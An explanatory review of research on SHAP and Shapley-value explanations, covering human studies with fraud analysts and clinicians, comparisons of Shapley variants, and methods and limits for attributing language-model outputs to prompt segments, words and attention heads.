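Testing whether explanations improve decisions requires comparing people who see a model's prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise an early SHAP experiment for leaving out this comparison. Five anaesthetists in that experiment judged a patient's risk of low blood oxygen better with a system that included SHAP explanations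 than with no system, so the prediction alone could have caused the whole improvement.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, compared how fraud analysts worked with and without explanations. Three professional analysts reviewed payments to an online retailer for which the retailer's model was too uncertain for an automatic decision. The analysts first worked from the payment data alone, then also saw the model's risk score, and finally saw the score with an explanation from SHAP or one of two other methods. Amarasinghe and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts but new payments.

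| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 s |
| Data, score and random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 s |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 s |

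In a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, seeing the model's score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about the level of guessing, as half of the selected payments were fraudulent. Adding SHAP explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, but the gain of 9 percentage points over the score alone was not statistically significant. The researchers had chosen their sample size to detect differences of 15 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller real benefit.

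For the repeat, Amarasinghe and colleagues used 500 payments per condition and the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%. They also let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work. Accuracy is a poor measure of the analysts' work at this fraud rate, because someone who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition.

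Amarasinghe and colleagues instead estimated the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. Under their assumptions, approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the retailer $300, including fees, penalties and the further fraud that lax checks attract. Refusing a legitimate $100 order costs only $80, because some of those customers pay another way and most will come back. The score raised accuracy mainly by reducing refusals of legitimate orders, the less expensive mistake, so it hardly changed the loss.

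Adding SHAP to the score did not significantly change the loss or the accuracy, but it slowed the analysts by 16 seconds per payment. In interviews, they said explanations helped them see which parts of the data to focus on.

In the placebo conditions, shown in the last two rows of the table, the explanations named random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an IP address. The analysts rated this information much lower, so they could tell something was wrong, but their decisions were about as good as with SHAP. They worked with SHAP first and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by then, which weakens the comparison. Practice is a less likely reason for the slower decisions with SHAP, because it normally makes people faster.

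### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Both fraud experiments used one version of SHAP, and another version might have helped the analysts more. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people. The cases came from five datasets, on maternal health, German loans, home-equity credit, personal income and card fraud. For each dataset the researchers trained a logistic regression and a LightGBM model.

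In each review, the participant saw the case's data and the model's risk score, usually with a bar chart of the four largest attributions and a short text based on them. The experiment randomly varied the version of the Shapley values and included reviews with no explanation. Each participant worked under several conditions, so differences in skill between people were less likely to be mistaken for effects of the explanations. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

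The researchers report most of the effects as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. If a participant reports strong confidence in 40% of decisions without an explanation, the odds are 40/60, or 0.67. An odds ratio of 1.58 would raise the odds to 1.05, a probability of 51%. That is an increase of 11 percentage points, not 58.

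| Source of values for absent features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Baseline of the mean | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Uniform: any value in a fixed range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
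| Joint-marginal: each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Counterfactual: values that would change the decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Filtered conditional: cases with chosen model outputs | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The first three columns of numbers are odds ratios. Those for correct decisions and confidence compare each version against giving no explanation, while those for clarity compare it against the average explanation.

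No version reliably improved accuracy, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. For the joint-marginal version, the published standard error gives a 95% interval for the odds ratio of about 0.82 to 1.74. If people were right in 70% of cases without an explanation, their accuracy with one would be between 66% and 80%. For marginal SHAP, the interval is about 0.53 to 1.09, which would mean an accuracy between 55% and 72%.

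Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write in their summary that explanations "consistently increased decision confidence". All eight odds ratios are above 1, but the researchers say that only the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions raised confidence substantially. The ratio of 1.11 for marginal SHAP could easily be due to chance.

Two of the three versions with the largest increases in confidence were also the least accurately computed. The researchers trained neural networks to estimate the Shapley values quickly, then checked the estimates against KernelSHAP. The top feature matched KernelSHAP's in 80% to 90% of cases for six of the versions, but in only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual one. The researchers conclude that the differences between versions come from the definitions and not from estimation errors, but this is hard to accept for the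 conditional and counterfactual versions. Participants seem to have gained confidence from charts that often ranked the wrong feature first, even under the definition used for that chart.

### Benchmark scores and clarity

The two versions that did best on the standard benchmarks received the two lowest clarity ratings from people. The zero baseline had the best deletion score, and the filtered conditional version had the best insertion score and the most concentrated attributions. The joint-marginal version, which ignores every relationship between features and so creates many unrealistic inputs, received the highest clarity rating.

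The zero baseline may be confusing because zero is often a strange value to compare with. No loan applicant is zero years old, and when software numbers the categories of a feature such as occupation, the choice of category zero can be arbitrary. The study did not test this explanation.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predicted how participants rated individual cases, after adjusting for case difficulty and participant experience. None of the scores had a positive association with clarity or confidence. The study therefore provides no evidence that a company's staff will find explanations clearer if the company selects them by deletion score. The scores may still be useful for checking an explanation against the model, since an accurate explanation of a complicated model can be confusing.

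Participants tended to be less confident when the attributions were more concentrated. The researchers say this contradicts the assumption that people understand simpler explanations more easily. But every chart had four bars, so a concentrated explanation, with one long bar and three short ones, gave participants as much to read as any other. Testing the assumption would require charts with different numbers of features.

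Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. For four of the five datasets, at most about 13% of participants said they knew the subject. Participants worked with tabular data in a controlled setting, and the researchers note that such experiments can't capture how people adapt to explanations over time.

Five of the seven authors list Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, as an affiliation. Feedzai employees also took part in the two earlier fraud studies, and Jesus and Bizarro co-wrote all three, so the studies are not independent confirmations of one another. However, the results are unfavorable to explanation software, and the 2026 team has published its review data for others to check.

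### Confidence and over-reliance

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues interpret higher confidence without higher accuracy as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when it is wrong. The danger is plausible, but their results don't establish it. Suppose a model gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them:

| Condition | Follow correct advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions |
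|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 |
| Explanation that makes people more compliant | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
| Explanation that raises only confidence | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 |

Accuracy is 68% in every row, and confidence could be higher in both rows with an explanation. In the second row, people accept twice as much wrong advice as in the first, but they also accept enough additional correct advice to offset it. In the third, they make the same decisions as in the first but feel surer about them. Researchers have to count how often people follow wrong advice, with and without explanations, to tell these cases apart.

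The 2026 fraud-review study does not report this count, but it does report that the odds of a correct decision fell steeply as the model's score moved further from the true outcome. Participants may have followed wrong scores, but some cases are hard for both people and models, and the figure doesn't show whether explanations made decisions worse. Other researchers could investigate this using the published data, which include the decisions, the model's predictions and the explanations shown.

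Amarasinghe and colleagues compared the analysts' reported confidence with how often they passed cases to senior colleagues. With the score alone, the analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions. This rose to 36% with explanations from LIME and 33% with TreeInterpreter, the third explainer in the study, while the rise to 27% with SHAP was not significant. Analysts acting on the extra confidence should have passed on fewer cases, but there was no significant change. People can thus report more confidence without behaving differently, though three analysts are too few to settle this.

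*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports how often people followed correct and wrong advice, with and without explanations. The explanations were written in ordinary language, not presented as SHAP charts. Participants followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They followed wrong advice 62.3% of the time with explanations and 60.0% without, a difference small enough to be chance. The explanations made people somewhat more willing to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice. A researcher who measured only overall accuracy could have mistaken this for better judgement.

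It also helps to record what people would have decided without the model. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out, then showed them an AI suggestion and let them change their answer. Some saw no explanation, and some of the others saw SHAP values as text or a bar chart. Accuracy rose from 65.5% before the suggestions to 72.3% after them. The suggestions were right in 11 of the 15 cases, or 73%, so a participant who accepted all of them would have done about as well.

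Many participants hardly looked at the explanations. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the second decision. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one SHAP explanation, and 87% of the participants who saw that explanation did not follow the instruction. The 87% figure overstates the inattention, because this was the easiest case and the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to keep reading. Still, higher accuracy after seeing advice with an explanation doesn't show that people used the explanation.

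Doctors may not turn to explanations when they most need them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), physicians in simulated cases paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but no more attention to the accompanying explanations. Their reports of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much they looked at them. Attention is only an indirect measure, since a doctor can use medical knowledge to reject a dangerous recommendation without reading the explanation.

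In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), most of the cardiovascular staff interviewed thought SHAP gave an excellent quick overview. Some wanted further explanations available when needed, such as what would change the prediction. One clinician would add these if the first explanation "isn't immediately convincing". This is a sensible way to save time, but a wrong prediction with a convincing SHAP chart would then get no further scrutiny. A hospital could test for this by showing staff cases it knows the model gets wrong and counting how often they accept the prediction with and without the chart.

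## Shapley values for language models, and inferences about reasoning

Most of the models in these studies take a fixed row of values, such as a borrower's income and debts. A language model takes a prompt of any length and returns text, so it has no fixed list of features and no single number to divide among them. To compute Shapley values, an analyst first has to decide which parts of the prompt to treat as players, how to leave one out, and how to turn an answer into a number.

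### Turning a prompt into a game

In *TokenSHAP*, Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024) used tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model reads, as the players. Larger parts of a prompt can also be players. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) treated each symptom as a player in a prompt that lists a patient's symptoms and asks which disease is most likely.

For a patient with fever, a cough and a rash, the software first prompts the model with all three symptoms and keeps the answer as a reference. It then prompts the model with every smaller set of symptoms, including none. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The value of each set, or coalition, is the similarity between its answer's embedding and the reference answer's. The usual Shapley formula then turns these values into credit for each symptom. If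 the model answers "measles" whenever the prompt mentions the rash and something else when it doesn't, the rash gets most of the credit.

Similarity is a crude measure, because "the patient has measles" and "the patient does not have measles" share most of their words and may have similar embeddings. Software with access to the model's probabilities can use those instead. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's score for "positive" when the model classifies film reviews. For question answering, it measures how probable the model's original answer remains after part of the text is hidden.

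A credit model can't run without an income, but a language model will answer almost any partial prompt, so an analyst who deletes part of a prompt may not notice that deletion is a choice of value function. For example, a prompt that lists only fever suggests that the patient has no other symptoms, rather than that the others are unknown. Kang and colleagues replace hidden words with a mask marker, which shows that something is missing but produces text unlike most of the model's training data.

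AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, use a method closer to marginal SHAP. They write each row of a financial table as text, ask a language model for a probability, and replace absent features with values from five typical rows, which are the centres of K-Means clusters. Hwang and colleagues found that this kind of background could give consistent but misleading rankings.

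Search assistants add retrieved documents to the prompt, so documents can be players too. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) treats them this way and acknowledges that it assumes the documents are independent. Documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap, however. If either of two documents is enough for the right answer, each gets 1/2. Adding a third with the same fact cuts each share to 1/3. A low share therefore doesn't mean the document lacked the answer, though this may be a fair way to divide a payment.

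*MaxShapley* (2025) credits sources without running the assistant again. A language model splits the finished answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A coalition's value is the weighted sum, over the key points, of the best score among its sources. A source that agrees with the answer therefore gets credit even if the assistant ignored it. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact Shapley values for a nearest-neighbour model, which matches text with similar stored examples. These values may not be exact for the language model.

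*Shapley in Context* (2026) argues that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are a reliable tool for interpreting language models because they have been proven to satisfy certain axioms, including some based on financial intuition. Like the uniqueness theorem, these proofs don't determine the players, baseline or value, which the analyst must choose.

### Cost and random answers

Each coalition needs its own run of the model, so a prompt with 20 segments needs 2²⁰ (1,048,576) runs. At one second per run, that takes about 12 days.

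Naudot and colleagues tried a method that needs fewer model runs. It moves a small window along the prompt and computes Shapley values only for the segments inside it, while everything outside stays in the prompt. With 20 segments and a window of three, there are 18 windows with 8 coalitions each, or 144 runs. But if the first and last segments contain the same fact, the method never removes both at once, so each gets a value of zero.

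AlMarri and colleagues sampled four random orders of the features and estimated that explaining one loan application with 21 features takes about 440 runs of the model. This seems too low, because they also say that the software makes about two evaluations per feature for each order, which comes to 840 runs with five background rows. Even at 440 runs each, explaining 250 applications takes 110,000 runs.

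Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get different answers. Suppose a loan prompt has two segments, income and job, and the value is 1 if the model recommends approval and 0 if it doesn't. The model always recommends approval when it sees both segments, never when it sees neither or only the job, and 60% of the time when it sees only the income. On average, income's share is 0.8 and the job's is 0.2.

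The calculation uses the income-only answer twice, once for each segment's share. If the software queries the model each time, it might get an approval and then a refusal. The shares are then 1 and 0.5, which add to 1.5, although the value rose only from 0 to 1. Naudot and colleagues prove that sampling a new answer each time can break completeness, and that storing and reusing each answer restores it.

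Stored answers can still be misleading. In the example, they produce shares of either 1 and 0 or 0.5 and 0.5, depending on which answer the software happened to store. Both pairs add up to 1, but neither is close to the average shares. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model seem less random than it is. An irrelevant segment can also get credit, because the answers to the prompts with and without it are stored separately and may differ by chance.

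Asking the model many times for each coalition and storing the average deals with these problems. With 100 answers per coalition, an approval rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. But 20 segments have about a million coalitions, so this would take over 100 million answers.

Naudot and colleagues tested their methods on the symptom prompts with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They compared each method's attributions with those from the full calculation without stored answers. As the number of symptoms varied, agreement was most stable for stored answers, less stable for a window of three, and least stable for removing one symptom at a time. The reference values were noisy because they came from fresh random answers. The experiment shows how well the calculations agree, but not whether any of them identifies the symptoms that the model relies on.

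### Words that act together

Joint effects are common in language, and an ordinary list of Shapley values doesn't show them. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a classifier scores this sentence +1, but scores it −1 with only "never" or only "fails" hidden, and 0 with both hidden. Adding "never" first lowers the score by 1, and adding it after "fails" raises the score by 2, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.5. "Fails" also gets +0.5. The list therefore shows two positive words, though either one alone makes the review negative.

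SPEX reports groups of words instead. It hides many sets of words, runs the model on each altered input, and describes the output as a sum of terms, each belonging to one group. It assumes only a few terms matter, which lets it find them without trying every group. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs for 100 features.

Their own method needs about a tenth as many. They found in a review task and an image-captioning task that when a group of words matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too, and the method uses this pattern. They hide random sets of words, train boosted trees to predict the language model's output from the list of hidden words, and extract the important groups from the trees.

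Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and image captions. Its descriptions predicted the model's output on newly masked inputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO, a linear regression that gives each feature one coefficient and sets many to zero. Hiding the features ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20% more than hiding those LASSO selected.

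This comparison leaves out SHAP because, in the SPEX experiments, it had predicted outputs for randomly masked text worse than a constant guess would. The SHAP values weren't necessarily wrong, since even exact Shapley values can predict such outputs badly. In the "never fails" example, adding up the exact values predicts a score of +0.5 when only one of the words is visible, but the actual score is −1. The $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, is −0.64. Shapley values divide one output among the words, while LASSO fits its coefficients to the same kind of masked-text outputs that the test asks it to predict.

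On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several articles, Kang and colleagues also found that SPEX recovered more of the sentences people had marked as necessary than two other methods for finding groups did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotators marked a flat list of sentences, while SPEX reports combinations, so the overlap is a weak test of those combinations. The annotations also show which sentences a person needs, and a model that learned the answer in training may use fewer.

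### Explaining a predictor of test results

Researchers also use SHAP to find out which questions a language model gets wrong. They describe each test question by a few features, train a small model to predict whether the language model will answer correctly, and apply SHAP to the small model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls this kind of small model an assessor.

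Chubarova, Kuleshova and colleagues (*BEAR-Bench*, 2026) did this for 16 models that read images as well as text. Their test has 1,000 questions about pages from business and scientific documents in English and Russian. They described each question by nine features, such as language, subject area, whether the page has figures, and the length of the correct answer. They then fitted a logistic regression for each model to predict its successes from these features. The AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.72, so the features predicted success only moderately well.

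On average, SHAP ranked subject area and language first, followed by the length of the correct answer, but answer length had the largest average coefficient. Mean absolute SHAP depends on a feature's average distance from its mean as well as on its coefficient. Although the features all had the same standard deviation, this distance is smaller for a skewed feature, as answer length probably is, than for an almost even split such as business or science. The averages also cover different numbers of models, 16 for SHAP and 13 for the coefficients, so skewness may not be the whole reason for the different rankings.

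Chubarova and colleagues conclude that models of different sizes "attend to different aspects of the input when generating answers". The analysis can't show this. One of the strongest predictors is the length of the correct answer, which the models can't attend to because they aren't given that answer.

Once trained, an assessor makes its predictions without running the language model, so replacing the language model would not change the assessor's SHAP values. These values show which features the assessor uses, and those features may only be correlated with the causes of the language model's failures.

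For example, suppose 80% of the Russian pages in a test have dense tables, but 20% of the English ones do. A language model answers 50% of questions about dense tables correctly and 90% of the others, whatever the language. An assessor given only the language correctly predicts 58% accuracy for Russian and 82% for English. If the background data contains equal numbers of Russian and English pages, the assessor's SHAP value for Russian is −12 percentage points. But translating a page and its question from English into Russian would not change the model's accuracy.

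One can test whether a feature that affects the assessor's predictions also affects the language model's answers by changing that feature in the question and asking the model again. For BEAR-Bench, this means giving the models the same page in English and Russian. The benchmark's English and Russian pages came from different sources, so they may differ in much more than language.

Such a check is easier in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026). The study trained models to predict how well language models agree with human graders, based on details such as the prompt and the language model's name and size. It then used SHAP to find what contributes to performance. The researchers control these details, so they can change only the prompt and grade the same student answers again. The SHAP ranking alone is ambiguous because a model's name determines its size, so either one can give the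 predictor information about size.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) predicts whether a language model will answer a question about code correctly, using measures of how hard the code is for people, and ranks these measures with SAGE. As a check on the measures, it also trains a "shadow model" to make the same prediction from the code itself. If the shadow model does much better, the measures leave out something that affects the language model's success.

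Even a good assessor can be wrong about individual questions. Among the questions GPT-4o got wrong, *PredictaBoard* (2025) examined the five on which its assessor had been most confident of success. They were short, and many seemed straightforward. A SHAP chart for one of these questions would explain why the assessor expected a correct answer, but not why GPT-4o got it wrong.

### Different programs with the same attributions

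When analysts apply SHAP to the language model itself, the values do describe that model's output. They still can't show how the model produced it. Suppose three programs approve an application if it meets at least two of three conditions:

| Program | How it decides | Conditions it reads if all three are met |
|---|---|---|
| Counter | Counts the conditions met and compares the count with 2 | All three |
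| Lookup table | Finds the case in a stored list of all eight possible cases | All three |
| Comparison | Returns the result of the first two conditions if they agree, and otherwise the result of the third | The first two |

In the background data, each condition is met half the time, independently of the others. For an application that meets all three, the chance of approval is 1/2 if nothing is known, 3/4 once one condition is known, and 1 once two are known. A condition therefore adds 1/4 if it comes first or second and nothing if it comes last, so its average contribution is 1/6.

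All three programs get these attributions because marginal SHAP, like conditional SHAP, depends only on a model's outputs and the background data. The comparison program returned its answer without reading the third condition, but that condition still gets 1/6, the same as each of the other two. Two language models get matching explanations for a prompt as long as they give the same outputs on the partial prompts that the explainer tries.

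In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for US insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation is meant to reflect the actual process behind a decision, even if imperfectly. A post-hoc rationalisation only has to be consistent with the system's observed behaviour. Sheh classes SHAP as post-hoc rationalisation and describes it as poking a box and coming up with a theory of what is inside.

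He also asks his audience whether they would change their opinion of a SHAP chart if they had judged it believing it came from a regression model, then learned that it came from a system that compares cases with stored examples. If the two systems had the same outputs, nobody could tell them apart by the chart.

AlMarri and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from SHAP, that the language models they tested are "poorly aware of their predictive mechanism". They had four models with 3 to 9 billion parameters predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They also asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, then compared the replies with the direction of the feature's SHAP values. Average agreement ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the model and prompt, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three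 options.

The question's wording makes it hard to judge whether the model's answers match its SHAP values. A "positive impact on the classification task" could mean that a higher value raises the predicted probability, or that the feature is useful. The question also wasn't about the model's own predictions, so an answer could be correct for bankruptcies in general and still not match the model's SHAP values. Even a clear mismatch would only show that the model had misdescribed how its output varies with the feature, because SHAP doesn't measure the mechanism behind that output.

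They also compared the language models with LightGBM, the boosted-tree program from the polyp study. The two ranked the features very differently, with average rank correlations between −0.19 and 0.15. AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the language models' "classification reasoning" differs greatly from LightGBM's process. This is partly sound, because exact values for the same cases and background can differ only if the outputs differ somewhere. But the values can't show what kind of process produced either set of outputs. The language models also predicted poorly, with AUCs between 0.43 and 0.67, so it isn't surprising that they responded to the features differently from a trained model.

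### Ruling out explanations

Attributions can still refute some claims about a model. If a segment of a prompt has a nonzero Shapley value that isn't due to random error, adding the segment changed the model's output for at least one coalition, so the model doesn't always ignore it. A value of zero is weaker evidence, because positive and negative effects can cancel, but an analyst can check the individual coalitions. If adding an applicant's name changed none of the answers, the name didn't matter in any version of the prompt that the software tried.

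*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) defends such methods more broadly, arguing that scientists can gain insight from a model's behaviour without fully understanding its mechanism if they treat explanations as approximations and test them rigorously. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* likewise rejects the objection that post-hoc methods provide mere rationalisations. These replies work well for claims about which inputs matter, but the comparison program shows why claims about the steps between input and output need other evidence.

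Kang and colleagues give an example of a useful hypothesis. They changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, leaving no reason to pull the lever. They asked GPT-4o mini whether it is true that one should not pull it, and the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative values to the two uses of "trolley". SPEX found that both uses, together with "pulling" and "lever", had a negative joint effect. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle.

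The attributions fit that suggestion, but the model might also have failed to use the word "away" correctly. One could test this by telling the same story with a runaway cart and a switch. A correct answer would support the idea that the familiar words caused the error, but it wouldn't show whether the model had recalled a stored answer or reasoned badly from the new text.

Kang and colleagues examined a model that described a picture as "A dog playing with a basketball". Showing the dog and the ball together made this description more probable than expected from their separate effects. They take this as a sign that the model understands how the two interact. But the model could also have learned that captions mentioning a dog and a ball often contain the word "playing". They also warn against over-interpreting the results of tools like SPEX.

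### Intervening inside the model

Telling the three approval programs apart requires changing something inside them. Suppose an application meets all three conditions. Resetting the counter program's count to zero after it has read two conditions would make it finish with a count of 1 and refuse the application. The comparison program has no count to reset, and if its finding that the first two conditions agree were changed, it would read the third and still approve. The lookup table's entry for this case could be changed without affecting any other case.

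The Shapley formula can also treat a model's internal parts as players. Ghorbani and Zou's *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applies it to the neurons of a neural network, with the network's performance as the payoff. Two networks with the same outputs can get different Shapley values, because switching off a part may affect one network but not the other.

Butler and colleagues ran a related experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model. The players were its attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text. They switched off sets of heads by setting their outputs to zero, and used the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history as the value. They studied three groups of three neighbouring layers, one each near the beginning, middle and end of the model.

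When only some attention heads were kept, the sets chosen with ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy on new questions than those chosen with LASSO or the best of 5,000 random sets. Joint effects among heads, especially heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the result in later layers. Choosing heads with ProxySPEX doesn't require Shapley values, though they can be calculated from its results.

The researchers changed the model's internal activity and recorded the effect on its answers, which gave them evidence they couldn't get by running SHAP on a prompt. Their results show that some heads matter more for these questions, but not what those heads do. A head might retrieve a fact about the Civil War, or it might help the model read multiple-choice questions on any subject, and removing it would lower the score in both cases.

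Switching off a head by setting its output to zero can also disrupt the heads that depend on it, because the head may never normally output zero. The same problem arises when a loan application is filled in with values that no applicant could have. If two heads do the same job, removing either one alone may have no effect, as in the "1 OR 1" example, but a method that finds joint effects can detect this by removing both.

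The value was also an average over many questions, so it doesn't explain any single answer. Butler and colleagues describe identifying which inputs matter as a step before finding out how the model computes with them. Researchers could investigate that computation by replacing a head's output with its output for a different question, instead of with zero. If the answer changed to fit the other question, that would be evidence that the head carries information specific to the question. They would still need to find out what that information is and how the later layers use it.
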